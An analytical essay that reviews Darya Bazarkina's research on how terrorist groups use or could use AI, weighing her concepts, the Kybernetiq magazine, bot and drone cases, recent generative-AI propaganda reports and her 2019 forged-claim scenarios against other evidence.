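# Darya Bazarkina on how terrorist organizations use, and could use, artificial intelligence

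## Bazarkina's work and its main concepts

Darya Bazarkina is a Russian political scientist who studies terrorism as a form of communication. She is a leading researcher at the Institute of Europe of the Russian Academy of Sciences and a professor at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, both in Moscow. Since 2019 she has written about how terrorist organizations use, or could use, artificial intelligence (AI) to recruit, deceive and frighten people. She wrote much of this work with Evgeny Pashentsev, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry. Both work for Russian state institutions, which matters when applying their definitions.

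### From the Red Army Faction to AI

Bazarkina did historical research before she turned to AI. Her first book, in 2010, was about the Red Army Faction, a far-left armed group in West Germany, and the messages that accompanied its attacks between 1971 and 1992. She then wrote two books on the European Union, one in 2013 on the communication side of terrorism and counter-terrorism, and one in 2014 on what counter-terrorist agencies could take from communication management. Her 2017 doctorate was also about the EU and its counter-terrorism. The Institute of Europe's publication list shows that a Moscow research center directed by Pashentsev published all three books, so their partnership is older than the work on AI.

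Bazarkina published three papers on AI in 2019, two of them with Pashentsev. The conference paper *Advanced technologies combating terrorism in the EU* (Bazarkina, 2019) describes how big data helps defenders track terrorist propaganda online. The journal article *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019) covers attackers' use of AI and is the source of most of the definitions below. The conference paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security* (Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues, 2019) proposes AI systems to support decisions in psychological warfare.

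After that, she published both alone and with co-authors. She wrote two more conference papers alone, one in 2020 on terrorists and advanced technologies and one in 2021 on AI and social engineering (manipulating people into doing something, disclosing information or believing something false). With Pashentsev and Greg Simons she edited a 2020 book on terrorism and psychological warfare, and with Pashentsev she wrote a 2020 article on the BRICS countries (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and a 2022 book chapter on AI attacks against political institutions. She also co-wrote five country chapters in *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (2024), from the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting. Her fullest recent text is a Russian monograph from 2024, which she wrote alone.

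### Communication in place of military strength

In that monograph, *Коммуникационное обеспечение антитеррористической деятельности Европейского союза в XXI веке* ("Communication provision of antiterrorist activities of the European Union in the 21st century"), Bazarkina (2024) starts from the observation that groups such as al-Qaeda and Islamic State are much weaker than the states they fight and often make up for it through communication. This brings them recruits and money and lets them set the agenda for news media and governments. After an attack, people urgently want to know who is hurt and whether they are still in danger. If nobody tells them in time, they look elsewhere, and Bazarkina considers the risk of manipulation greatest at this point.

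If she is right, a technology that only produces messages can matter to a terrorist group even if it doesn't improve the group's weapons. Islamic State is a slightly awkward example, though, because it drew the most foreign recruits while it held cities in Iraq and Syria, which makes it hard to separate the effect of its propaganda from that of holding territory.

Bazarkina takes her definition of terrorism from EU law, which lists acts such as killing, taking hostages and destroying infrastructure. These acts count as terrorism when the aim is to intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilize a country's basic structures. In 2008 the EU added public incitement, recruitment and training to the offences linked to terrorism, and she reads the change as recognition that communication is part of terrorism itself.

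Bazarkina distinguishes three branches of terrorism by ideology, because ideology determines what groups write in their programs and proclamations. Far-left groups justify attacks in Marxist language, while far-right attackers appeal to racial theory or aggressive chauvinism. She uses the term "quasi-religious terrorism" for al-Qaeda, Islamic State and similar groups, and objects to "Islamist" and "jihadist". She argues that the religious language serves mainly political goals and that the usual labels insult religious organizations that condemn terrorism. She considers treating these groups as religious one of the EU's main communication mistakes.

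Bazarkina reduces the five categories used by Europol, the EU's police agency, to three. She leaves out separatist terrorism and places single-issue groups, mostly animal-rights militants, with the far left. Her scheme also reflects her political view that terrorists who talk of social change distort Marxism and the ideas of national liberation movements, while fascism is perhaps the only ideology that is violent without any distortion. Readers can use the three labels without sharing that view.

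Bazarkina also argues that economic and political crises raise public support for terrorist organizations, and that the number of attacks last rose noticeably when the economic downturn began. She supports this with a table of Europol's counts for the EU. The last column in the table here is the sum of her three columns.

| Year | Far-left | Far-right | Quasi-religious | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
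| 2006 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 57 |
| 2007 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| 2008 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| 2009 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | 45 | 0 | 3 | 48 |
| 2011 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| 2012 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 2013 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 2014 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 2015 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 39 |
| 2016 | 27 | 1 | 13 | 41 |
| 2017 | 24 | 5 | 33 | 62 |
| 2018 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 27 |
| 2019 | 26 | 6 | 7 | 39 |
| 2020 | 25 | 4 | 13 | 42 |
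| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| 2022 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 28 |

Far-left attacks rose with the financial crisis, from 28 in 2008 to 40 and then 45, but the rest of the table gives little support to her argument. The highest far-left count, 55, was in 2006, before the crisis. By 2014 the count had dropped to 13, although southern Europe was still in serious economic trouble, and it did not increase in the 2020 recession. The steepest later rise was in quasi-religious attacks, from 2 in 2014 to 33 in 2017, while the EU economy was recovering.

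Greece may account for part of the early rise. In the 2024 article *The Threat of the Far-Left and Anarchist Terrorism in the EU*, Bazarkina dates a new phase of "violent activism" in Greece to December 2008, when numerous new groups began to emerge. That timing fits the recession as a cause, but it also fits Greek politics, and EU totals are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

Newer figures make a purely economic explanation even less likely. The magazine Security Management reported in *EU Terror Incidents Increased in 2023 as Groups Leveraged Societal Divisions* that attacks rose from 28 in 2022 to 120 in 2023, of which 32 were left-wing or anarchist. The total fell to 58 in 2024, including 21 left-wing or anarchist attacks and one right-wing attack, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2025* (2025). ASIS International gives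 a total of 45 for 2025. Because the total roughly quadrupled in one year and halved in the next, it is probably not following the economy. The totals also include attacks that police foiled, 19 of the 58 in 2024, so they partly reflect police work.

Attack counts may be the wrong measure because Bazarkina's argument is about public support. In *Right-Wing Terrorism in the European Union* (2025), she reports that far-right attacks in the EU had become rarer and less deadly while the far right's social base grew.

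### The definitions

The central term in the joint work is psychological security, the protection of individuals, groups and the public from harmful psychological influence. Bazarkina and Pashentsev took it from earlier Russian writers, including G. V. Grachev, who wrote of protection from information factors that "cause dysfunctional social processes". They found no existing definition for relations between states, so they wrote their own, which defines international psychological security as the protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences. These influences include deliberate efforts by states, non-state groups or supranational bodies to destabilize the international situation for competitive advantage. The scenarios in the same article, in which terrorists forge statements to set allied governments against each other, illustrate the idea.

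Malicious use of AI, which the two authors abbreviate as MUAI, is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. It overlaps with the concerns of cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data, but the two are different things. The clearest account of the difference is by Pashentsev alone, in his introduction to the 2024 report of the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting. He sets out three levels of threat to psychological security:

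- People spread a distorted picture of AI, through horror stories or inflated promises. AI itself plays no direct part.
- Attackers use AI for something else, such as a drone strike or a cyberattack on infrastructure, and any fear is a side effect.
- Attackers use AI primarily to do psychological damage.

Pashentsev normally counts a terrorist drone attack among the threats whose psychological harm is a side effect, but he considers it a primarily psychological threat if the attackers surround it with a broad information campaign. A deepfake, an AI-made video, image or audio recording that imitates a person, can do psychological damage without a computer break-in, so a security team that looks only for intrusions would miss it.

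Communication provision is Bazarkina's own term for the measures that support an organization's work through communication: management decisions, internal information channels, and messages to audiences inside and outside the organization. Propaganda covers only some of those messages.

Her far-left cases show why the internal channels matter. She cites the view that the Red Army Faction lost mainly because every member knew the leadership, so police could reconstruct the whole network from papers found on arrested members. The Informal Anarchist Federation in Italy avoided this because its groups didn't need to know one another. They had no constant contact and communicated mostly through their attacks and the internet. Someone who studied only the two groups' leaflets would miss this difference. In the monograph she applies the term mainly to the authorities that fight terrorism.

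The 2019 article also sorts malicious uses of AI by how close they are to practice:

- current practice;
- capabilities that exist but that nobody has yet used maliciously;
- future capabilities, which the authors want experts to assess for the short, medium and long term;
- unidentified risks, "the unknown in the unknown".

This is probably the most useful tool in the article, because it lets a reader separate evidence from conjecture. Bazarkina and Pashentsev do not always apply it. In one passage they place international terrorism among the actors capable of malicious use "in the future". A few pages later they write that terrorists have already used AI mechanisms, and mention drones and the study of victims' vulnerabilities. Many drones fly without AI, so a drone attack belongs under current practice only if it used AI.

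Her solo conference paper, *The Threat of Using Advanced Technologies by Terrorists* (2020), argues more carefully that terrorists' documented use of drones, encryption programs and social media monitoring tools suggests they will be able to use other technologies once ordinary consumers can get them. This is a fair argument that terrorists have the capability, but showing that a group has used it takes separate evidence.

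### Who decides which influence is negative

The definitions of psychological security depend on the words "negative" and "harmful" but give no test for either. For example, an official might give a newspaper genuine documents showing that a security agency ignored warnings before a bombing, and trust in the agency might then collapse and angry crowds gather. Nothing in the documents is false, but the definitions do not mention truth, so a minister could easily call the crowds a dysfunctional social process. The international definition would fit even better if a rival state published the same documents to weaken the government.

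Bazarkina's monograph offers a basis for a narrower standard. In it, she wants to protect society from terrorist propaganda, disinformation and manipulation, and from distorted reporting after an attack. She writes that the public needs fresh and authentic information in a crisis. A rule that counted only deception and incitement to violence as harmful would not cover the leak.

A lawful protest campaign is a harder case. Its organizers want to change how people feel about their government. They may choose their slogans with sentiment analysis, software that infers opinions and emotions from what people write, and if they succeed the government may well become unstable. Bazarkina's writings differ in how they treat protest. According to the monograph, terrorists discredit the idea of revolution as progress, and with it the protest movement that arises within civil society. Averkin and colleagues,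 however, list the strategists of "color revolutions" alongside terrorist and criminal groups as actors in psychological warfare. "Color revolutions" refers to mass protests that brought down governments in Georgia, Ukraine and elsewhere, and Russian officials use the term for protests that they regard as the work of foreign powers. Averkin and colleagues may mean only organizers who deceive people on behalf of a foreign state, but someone would still have to distinguish those organizers from citizens with a grievance.

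In practice that is usually the state. A footnote in Bazarkina's monograph shows how far this can go. Where the text mentions Facebook, the footnote says that Russia has designated its owner, Meta, as extremist. Pakhomenko (2026) used interviews and quantitative data in *Blurring Terrorism and War*, a policy brief on counter-terrorism enforcement in Russia, partly to help prevent the use of global counter-terrorism instruments for political repression. An official with a broad enough idea of psychological security could even use the concept against a pessimistic forecast about jobs. Pashentsev gives horror stories about robots putting everyone out of work as an example of a malicious picture of AI, yet his 2019 article with Bazarkina repeats forecasts that 30 percent or more of jobs will disappear within two to three decades. He counts a picture as malicious only if it is deliberately distorted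 for the benefit of antisocial groups, but someone still has to judge the motive.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev saw at least part of this problem. After advising governments to use AI to make anti-terrorist content more attractive, they call it "completely unacceptable" to improve perception management, the steering of what people believe, for the benefit of corrupt elites. They apply this to open dictatorships and also to elites behind a democratic facade, whom they consider more dangerous. So their concept does cover governments, and the article doesn't endorse all state propaganda. But they don't say who could tell a government that it is misusing perception management. They do ask for independent teams of specialists, but to assess what malicious AI can do. Deciding whether a leak or a protest is an attack would take a different kind of body, such as a court that can rule against the government.

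## What terrorist groups already do with AI and related technology

Bazarkina treats terrorist use of AI as already under way, but her evidence mixes propaganda about AI, ordinary digital tools such as bots and drones, and AI itself. Only AI itself counts as current practice in the 2019 classification, and almost none of her cases qualify. The better evidence comes from other researchers and journalists, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

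### Kybernetiq and its science fiction

Bazarkina's most original evidence is a close reading of *Kybernetiq*, a German-language online magazine that taught supporters of groups like al-Qaeda and Islamic State about computing and encryption. Three issues appeared, in December 2015, November 2016 and December 2017. F. Lenglachner had published a study of its technical advice in 2018, but Bazarkina looked at how it worked as propaganda, mainly in the science fiction novel that the editors serialized at the back of each issue.

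Observers disagree about who published *Kybernetiq*. The Middle East Media Research Institute (MEMRI), a Washington organization that monitors and translates jihadist media, attributes the magazine to Islamic State in *ISIS Launches German-Language Cyber Jihad Magazine 'Kybernetiq'* (2016), because the first issue appeared on social media accounts related to the group. According to RFE/RL's *Jihadists Launch Tech Magazine Focusing On Cryptography*, the makers told the broadcaster that they "aren't from ISIS" and would not say whether they belonged to another group. Bazarkina reports that Bavaria's domestic intelligence office thought the makers were closer to al-Qaeda and believed that the publisher had left Bavaria for Syria, while Saxony's office did not tie the magazine to any particular organization.

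She leaves the question open and asks what the editors gained from anonymity. At first it presumably hid them from the security services. Later, she suggests, it could separate the magazine from organizations that had disappointed their supporters, and she mentions Islamic State's military defeat in Syria in 2019. The last issue came out more than a year before that defeat, so the second benefit can only explain why old issues might keep their appeal.

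The novel, *Die Einheit* ("Unity"), is set in a future Middle East where a nuclear or chemical attack has killed nearly all Iraqis. Iraq is now part of an Iranian empire ruled by an AI named after Ayatollah Khomeini. To win its subjects' trust, the AI gives them idols that secretly spray medical nanoparticles, which counteract the weapons the AI itself used. The heroes fight for a "United Islamic Emirate of Sham" (Sham is an Arabic name for Syria and the lands around it). They have combat robots, heat-sensing contact lenses and remote-controlled cyborg spiders, and their task is to build a "counter-AI" to defeat the enemy's.

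Bazarkina identifies this emirate with Islamic State's former territory and concludes that the novel in effect supports the group's ideology. But the name may instead point to al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, which would fit the Bavarian assessment. Islamic State had declared a caliphate in 2014, and the al-Qaeda branch used the term "emirate" more.

Bazarkina's reading of the technology is more convincing. In the novel, the people whom the AI manipulates have blind faith, while the heroes combine sincere belief with common sense. The preface to the first issue complains that Muslims are portrayed as backward people who demonize the progress of unbelievers, and it calls on readers to learn to use technology responsibly. The novel and the preface therefore condemn AI in enemy hands while encouraging readers to want an AI of their own.

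In the second and third issues, the editors added links to the research that had inspired them. Some links were to hobbyist material, such as Wikipedia's entry on Morse code and a kit for steering a live cockroach that costs about $220. Others were about synthetic media: an AI-generated video of Barack Obama, work by the chip company NVIDIA on converting one image into another, and Adobe Voco, a program that could produce new speech from samples of a person's voice. The editors therefore knew about deepfakes by the end of 2017, though the study gives no evidence that they could make one.

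From the magazine's content Bazarkina infers three groups of people whom it could help to recruit:

- young people who are keen on technology or cyberpunk, including computer science students, people who modify video games and, for propaganda work, design students;
- professionals in information technology, whom she considers rarer recruits because pay matters most to them and terrorists try to recruit cheaply;
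- a wide audience interested in politics, science fiction and new technology, some of whom might pass the propaganda on without meaning to.

She also thinks the magazine may have addressed native German speakers worried about economic and political crises. Al-Qaeda's propaganda in the EU in the 2000s appealed mainly to migrants who felt cut off from the majority.

Bazarkina infers all of this about readers from the texts themselves. She gives no download figures, cites no interviews with readers and names no recruit who was first drawn in by the magazine. A computer science student who likes cyberpunk might find the novel silly. To test her idea, a researcher would have to search court files or interview convicted supporters to find out what they had read. She writes that the deciding factor in terrorist propaganda is the audience's dissatisfaction with its own life, often combined with social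 isolation, and a taste for science fiction doesn't reliably indicate either.

Propaganda about technology is also weak evidence of what attackers do. *Kybernetiq* appeared weeks after the Paris attacks of November 2015, when many people speculated that the attackers had relied on encryption. Alex Krasodomski of the think tank Demos told RFE/RL that the network behind the attacks seemed to have used ordinary text messages.

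Bazarkina's 2020 conference paper, which is mainly about the image of advanced technology in terrorist propaganda, covers the same magazine. She describes a new "high-tech" ideal of the terrorist as part fanatic and part skilled hacker. She writes that such propaganda may be a prelude to a more dangerous phase, in which attackers are very hard to detect and carry out more destructive attacks from a distance. The magazine supports only the starting point of this forecast, that some propagandists wanted technically skilled recruits.

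### Bots

A bot is a program that posts or answers messages automatically. In the 2024 monograph, Bazarkina reports that Islamic State created thousands of them on Twitter in 2015 to spread propaganda, raise money and recruit. The bots also detected keywords and sent streams of messages supporting the group, which made it hard for its opponents to communicate. On the messaging app Telegram, supporters of Islamic State and al-Qaeda used bots to give access to archives of leaders' speeches, pass on holiday greetings, sign people up for training courses and take questions about moving to Syria or Iraq.

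Neo-Nazi groups of various sizes followed, with Telegram bots that announced marches and conferences, supplied posters and stickers, and listed other extremist channels. The bots also let people exchange information anonymously, including about people the groups planned to attack.

Bazarkina takes all of these cases from MEMRI's reports. MEMRI's staff look at the accounts directly, so their reports are reasonable evidence of what a bot did. They are less reliable on who was behind it, as the argument over *Kybernetiq* shows. The number of bots is also uncertain. MEMRI's *Jihadis Shift To Using Secure Communication App Telegram's Channels Service* mentions only "a handful" of Islamic State bots on Telegram.

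For *Automating Terror*, Alrhmoun, Winter and Kertész (2023) collected about 1.2 million data points between February and September 2021 from 3,940 public Telegram groups and channels that supported Islamic State. Only 258 of the 16,682 accounts they looked up had public usernames. Telegram requires every bot's username to end in "bot", which allowed the researchers to identify 106 bots.

These bots published content, moderated discussions and controlled access to groups, for example by admitting new members and blocking people who broke the rules. They fell into two main clusters, one that helped supporters talk to each other and one that helped distribute content. Volunteers built most of them and advertised their services to other supporters. Alrhmoun and colleagues argue that the freedom Telegram gives bot developers is a central reason Islamic State stayed on it for years, although other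 platforms are more secure.

This supports Bazarkina's view that bots matter to these groups, but it also shows how little technology the groups need. A program can follow simple rules to answer a keyword with a prepared message, admit a new member or fetch a file. Bazarkina writes that terrorists use bots to widen their audience among active users of "existing AI products", which counts the bots as AI, but she doesn't show that any of them contained it.

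When Islamic State took the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, it used an app to automatically post 40,000 synchronized tweets in a day. Alrhmoun and colleagues call this a precursor of the group's later experiments, though they note that bots did not technically drive it.

### Appeals for skilled recruits

Bazarkina bases her claim that terrorists want AI developers on public appeals from 2021, again taken from MEMRI. In March a media group affiliated with al-Qaeda advertised for people with media skills, and later that month it asked supporters to create new platforms outside Telegram. It also regularly asked for volunteers to produce media content or break into digital systems. In May supporters of Islamic State looked for programmers who knew PHP, Python, HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

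Bazarkina says the May appeal may be indirect evidence of interest in AI. Even that is a generous reading, because although Python is common in AI work, someone who wanted to build a website would ask for the same five skills. She is less careful about the March appeals. She presents them as evidence that terrorists want to attract AI developers as well as users, but the requests she describes are for media work, platforms and hacking.

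Bazarkina admits that there is no systematic public data on how many information technology specialists these groups have recruited, and that researchers have to judge mainly from the number and sophistication of attacks. One of her examples is a 27-year-old programmer with a degree from the University of Westminster, identified in 2015 from propaganda videos. He was Mohammed Emwazi, and the videos showed him with hostages whom Islamic State killed, so a technical degree evidently doesn't mean that a recruit does technical work.

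Another of her cases suggests that Islamic State lacked developers, at least in the 2010s. Its supporters had a social network in Arabic, English and French as an alternative to Facebook, but the group had bought it online. She concludes, following Europol, that terrorists used open-source communication tools and were not yet developing their own.

### Games and drones

The video-game cases come from published articles on games and radicalization. Islamic State's recruitment videos borrowed imagery from *Grand Theft Auto* and *Call of Duty*, and far-right terrorists later did the same. Bazarkina links these cases to AI because game studios use it to make games more realistic and absorbing, so propaganda cut from game footage may become more effective. Propagandists would need only a video editor to benefit from the studios' use of AI.

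She also mentions *Holy Defense*, a Hezbollah-sponsored game about fighting Islamic State. Its developers said they used AI, and Bazarkina lists it as the work of Islamic State's opponents. But the EU, whose definition of terrorism she follows, classes Hezbollah's military wing as a terrorist organization, so the game could also be an example of terrorist use of AI. It would be a modest example, since game developers often use "AI" to mean the rules that control a game's characters.

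Bazarkina's position on drones changed. In 2019, she and Pashentsev wrote that terrorists had "already used AI mechanisms" and gave drones as an example, but they provided no case or source. Elsewhere in the article, they list drones that deliver explosives among the possible misuses of commercial AI systems, and they add that defenders need AI to track and neutralize terrorists' drones. Both passages are about what could happen, not actual cases.

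In her single-author monograph, Bazarkina describes propaganda that encourages lone supporters to commit arson, including with drones, and attempts by Islamic State supporters to buy drones in Denmark and send them to Iraq and Syria. She then states that these drones were not equipped with AI, but that experts fear future ones could be. She is clearly retreating from the 2019 claim, though she doesn't mention it. Her evidence supports the change, which moves AI-equipped drones from current practice to possible future use.

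Bazarkina also cites a 2018 attack on a Russian military base in Syria by a "swarm" of drones, but she doesn't report that AI guided them. They may have flown preset routes at the same time rather than coordinating with one another, as drones in a true swarm do. On what AI could add, she cites *Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 report that the United Nations' counter-terrorism center (UNCCT) and crime research institute (UNICRI) offered as an early warning about potential uses.

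The monograph also gives no clear support for the other half of the 2019 claim, about victims' vulnerabilities. The closest case is that of far-right activists in the United States who, from 2017, published opponents' personal data and used a malicious link to trick suspected anti-fascists into revealing their computers' addresses, an ordinary deception that works without AI.

### Generative AI since 2023

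The latest dated case in Bazarkina's chapter on AI is the appeal of May 2021, which predates the public release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By the time her monograph appeared, *The Next Paradigm Shattering Threat* (Wells, March 2024) had reported that terrorists and violent extremists had begun to experiment with various generative AI tools to make propaganda. Wells judged the experiments "relatively limited so far".

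Synthetic video is now the easiest use to document, because anyone can examine the videos. In March 2025 an account that supported Islamic State released an AI-generated video. Stevenson's *Technology evolves the tactics* discusses it as an example of AI in training and support for attacks. By September 2026 such material had become a distinct style. *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes younger jihadist supporters who have adopted cheap AI-generated content and are changing the look of extremist propaganda. The makers are mostly scattered supporters, so a headline that says Islamic State uses AI may refer to a teenager unknown to the group's commanders.

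AI translation is harder to trace because a good translation doesn't reveal how it was made, but it may matter more to a group's daily work. *When AI Agents Recruit*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, argues that generative AI lets terrorist groups do without human translators such as the Indonesian cleric Aman Abdurrahman. Bolpagni's *AI-powered Translation* (2025) suggests that AI translation may be a new way to spread Islamic State's propaganda, and notes that the movement has adopted AI despite "theological quibbles".

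Islamic State's media have tried to settle those quibbles. The group's Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan, has printed guides to AI in its English-language magazine. Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, describes an issue that opens by comparing AI to fire, which can light a home or burn it down, and then gives tips on chatbots. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Extremists are using AI to build propaganda* (2026) records that in July 2026 the institute's Moustafa Ayad also spoke of guidelines on AI from Islamic State media.

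Ten years earlier, *Kybernetiq*'s editors had also told believers to stop fearing technology and use it responsibly. This similarity is good support for Bazarkina's argument that terrorist propaganda adapts to technical change. The advice is now easier to follow, because a reader of the Khorasan magazine can open a chatbot the same evening, whereas nobody in 2015 could build a "counter-AI" after reading a short story. The guides are evidence of encouragement, but they don't show how many followers took the advice.

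Minniti (2025) goes further, writing in *Automated Recruitment* that the role of AI in terrorist recruitment "has grown exponentially". Supporting that claim would require counts from several dates.

Harmouch (2026), in *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State are both adopting AI*, points out that al-Qaeda and Islamic State also approach the technology differently. Her Newsweek Japan article, *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist organizations using AI?"), lists propaganda, translation and attack planning among the uses. It contrasts Islamic State, which wants tools that are useful immediately, with al-Qaeda, which takes a longer view. Bazarkina's label "quasi-religious terrorism" covers both groups and hides this difference, which matters for predicting what each will do next.

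Researchers also have to separate the far right's use of AI from its opinions about AI. *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) ("Extreme-right perspectives on artificial intelligence"), from apabiz, a German archive that monitors the far right, deals with how extreme-right media see the technology. Such opinions are evidence of interest, as *Kybernetiq* was. Wells's finding about propaganda experiments covers violent extremists in general, but the last far-right cases Bazarkina herself gives are the neo-Nazi bots and the exposure of opponents' data.

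The most serious reports concern the use of chatbots to plan attacks, and they rest on testimony and accusation. Skai.gr's *ISIS και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) ("ISIS and Artificial Intelligence"), a Greek news report from September, relays accounts by former members of Islamic State and the Nigerian group Boko Haram. They describe an organized network whose members used AI models and exchanged techniques, including for weapons and attacks. If their accounts are accurate, this is the strongest evidence so far that a terrorist organization, and not only its admirers, has used AI. Former members know things that outsiders can't, but they may exaggerate, and a group that asks a chatbot about a weapon is still far from having a working one.

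Police cases involving AI also include individuals. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager suspected of planning a school attack motivated by an extremist ideology, and alleged that the teenager had used AI in the potential planning. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, opens with this case and cautions that its details are still concealed. Until a court makes them public, it is impossible to say whether the chatbot gave the suspect anything that an ordinary search would not have, or whether any terrorist group was involved.

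## What AI could add to recruitment, deception and provocation

Bazarkina expects AI to matter to terrorists mainly because it can take over time-consuming work from recruiters and propagandists. In her 2024 monograph, she writes that AI could fundamentally change how terrorists recruit. In their 2019 article, she and Pashentsev make the broader claim that malicious use of AI raises threats to international psychological security to a "qualitatively new level". Both claims are forecasts, and neither text includes a documented case of the methods it describes.

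### How a recruiter works

Bazarkina describes how a human recruiter approaches someone on a social network or messaging app. The recruiter needs time to get to know the person and asks personal questions, such as whether they want a family or have problems at work. From the answers, the recruiter learns what the person feels is missing, then promises it to them if they join the organization. The promise might be a happy marriage, recognition or a career.

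She thinks AI could shorten this process. Sentiment analysis could reveal a person's habits, strengths and weaknesses from their behavior online, and face recognition could find pictures of them on sites that don't give their name. Recruiters could then use deepfakes to create a persona the person is likely to trust. One recruiter could run several personas at once, varying their age, sex and level of education to suit different people.

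Bazarkina bases her description of human recruiters on a 2016 Russian advice sheet on how to tell that Islamic State is recruiting you. The sheet is a reasonable guide to what strangers do online, but many people entered extremist movements through friends, family or religious communities, as Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. Recruiters also often used face-to-face meetings, which an invented persona can't attend, to strengthen a commitment that had begun online.

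Even online, the gain depends on which part of the work AI takes over. Suppose a recruiter spends ten hours studying each person and forty hours talking to them. If software did the studying, the recruiter could handle a quarter more people in the same time, a useful but hardly fundamental change. If software also did the talking, the number of people would no longer be limited by the recruiter's hours. Bazarkina's argument therefore depends on a program that can hold a long conversation, and she doesn't mention one in this passage.

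According to the monograph, if attackers could stay at a safe distance, propagandists could also promise certain success instead of martyrdom, which might tempt people who are hesitating. Bazarkina adds that a group could deliberately use autonomous machines to relieve attackers of personal responsibility. This is speculative, and a group that has spent years glorifying martyrs might lose some supporters by changing its message.

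Bazarkina counts recruitment as social engineering. The Institute of Europe lists her 2021 conference paper on that subject as *Artificial Intelligence Enhancing Social Engineering in Terrorism*. Her chapter in *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023), edited by Pashentsev, is about current and future threats from terrorists' use of AI.

### Two scenarios from 2019

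In one of two scenarios that Bazarkina and Pashentsev developed together, a chatbot poses as someone who shares the politics of a person whom terrorists want to attack. After a series of killings, the terrorists may openly claim responsibility, hoping to undermine citizens' confidence in their government, provoke unrest and attract new recruits. Alternatively, they may forge claims of responsibility from allied governments, hoping to deceive national leaders into a rash decision, possibly even the use of military force.

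In the other scenario, terrorists use forecasting software to time killings to coincide with predicted unrest, then spread false messages about who was responsible. They may pose as a national liberation movement and blame the government. They may also forge statements in which a government agency or a large religious organization appears to claim the killings as just punishment. They aim to win over angry and frightened believers, especially in countries that already have sectarian tensions. The messages could also blame a foreign government and so cause unrest in countries allied with it.

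The forecasting is probably the least important part of this. The example is EMBERS, a United States intelligence research program from 2012 that processed about five million messages a day, and the discussion covers only what might happen if terrorists obtained something similar. A group can often see unrest coming just by reading the news. The forged statement would do most of the political damage, and it doesn't depend on a forecast.

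After presenting their scenarios, Bazarkina and Pashentsev write that their study "confirms our hypothesis". It can't do that, because they invented the events. A scenario can show that a chain of events is conceivable, and it may help defenders find a weak point, but it doesn't show how likely the chain is. Each extra step makes the chain less likely. For the forged claims to start a military confrontation, the chatbot has to deceive its target, the attack has to succeed, and a government has to believe the forgery and then respond with force. Nobody knows the real chances, but if each of these four steps had an even chance once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of about 6 percent.

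Bazarkina puts the point more cautiously in *AI Technology May Threaten Int'l Psychological Security*, the Iranian Tasnim News Agency's report on the research. She says there that cheaper AI "might elevate" the threat of terrorist acts to a fundamentally new level.

### Four premises

The scenarios rest on a more general argument, which the 2019 article presents partly as a list of things that make a crisis harder to manage. It has four premises:

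1. Terrorists adopt technology once it is cheap.
2. They can combine several tools in one operation.
3. AI speeds up a crisis and leaves governments less time to think.
4. Distrust of institutions and rivalry between states magnify the effect.

The idea that cheap technology reaches terrorists is well supported. UNCCT and UNICRI describe terrorists as early adopters of emerging technologies. Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argue in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that terrorists are quick to adopt new ways to communicate, as they did with newspapers, television and social media. For attacks, they argue, terrorists still prefer whatever is at hand, cheap and easy. This distinction helps Bazarkina's case, because her main subject is communication.

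But a low price isn't always enough to make AI useful to terrorists. A jihadist group could lose authority if its supporters learned that a machine had written its religious texts, and in 2025 only 13 percent of people in Chad, which faces a severe terrorist threat, used the internet. Criminals' success with a tool is also poor evidence of what terrorists will do with it. President Obama said in 2009 that al-Qaeda wanted to carry out cyberattacks, and criminals have since made a business of hacking, but in May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues still knew of no destructive cyberattack that anyone could confidently attribute to a terrorist organization.

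Terrorists have combined methods before. Byman and Subrahmanian give the example of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which combined aircraft hijacking with suicide terrorism. But both methods were already familiar, and CSIS describes most groups as conservative because a failed experiment can expose their members. Combining several unfamiliar programs would be riskier. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on extremist uses of AI that can produce text, images, sound and video, Baele finds these uses "sporadic and disjointed" so far, with no coherent strategy behind them.

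The claim about speed is most convincing for the first hours after an attack. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, amateur investigators online wrongly named a student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the accusation spread to traditional media without the help of AI. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make such falsehoods more numerous and more realistic, and they mention false claims of responsibility as one possible use. Islamic State's Afghan branch has already produced deepfake news bulletins to publicize a real attack, but that is very different from impersonating a government.

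It is less clear that a forged claim would rush national leaders into a mistake. An ally accused of murder can deny it by telephone within minutes, so the version involving allied governments seems the weakest part of the scenarios. Rivals who barely speak would be easier to set against each other. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also concede that people perceive a crisis much as they always have, and that the public reacts more to how deadly an attack is than to the technology behind it.

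Distrust probably makes all of this worse. Besides rivalry between states, the two authors mention economic crises, loss of confidence in political parties and fear of losing jobs to machines. But distrust also magnifies the effect of a crude rumor or an ordinary bombing, so although it helps explain why an attack with AI might do great political damage, it doesn't explain why the damage would be of a new kind.

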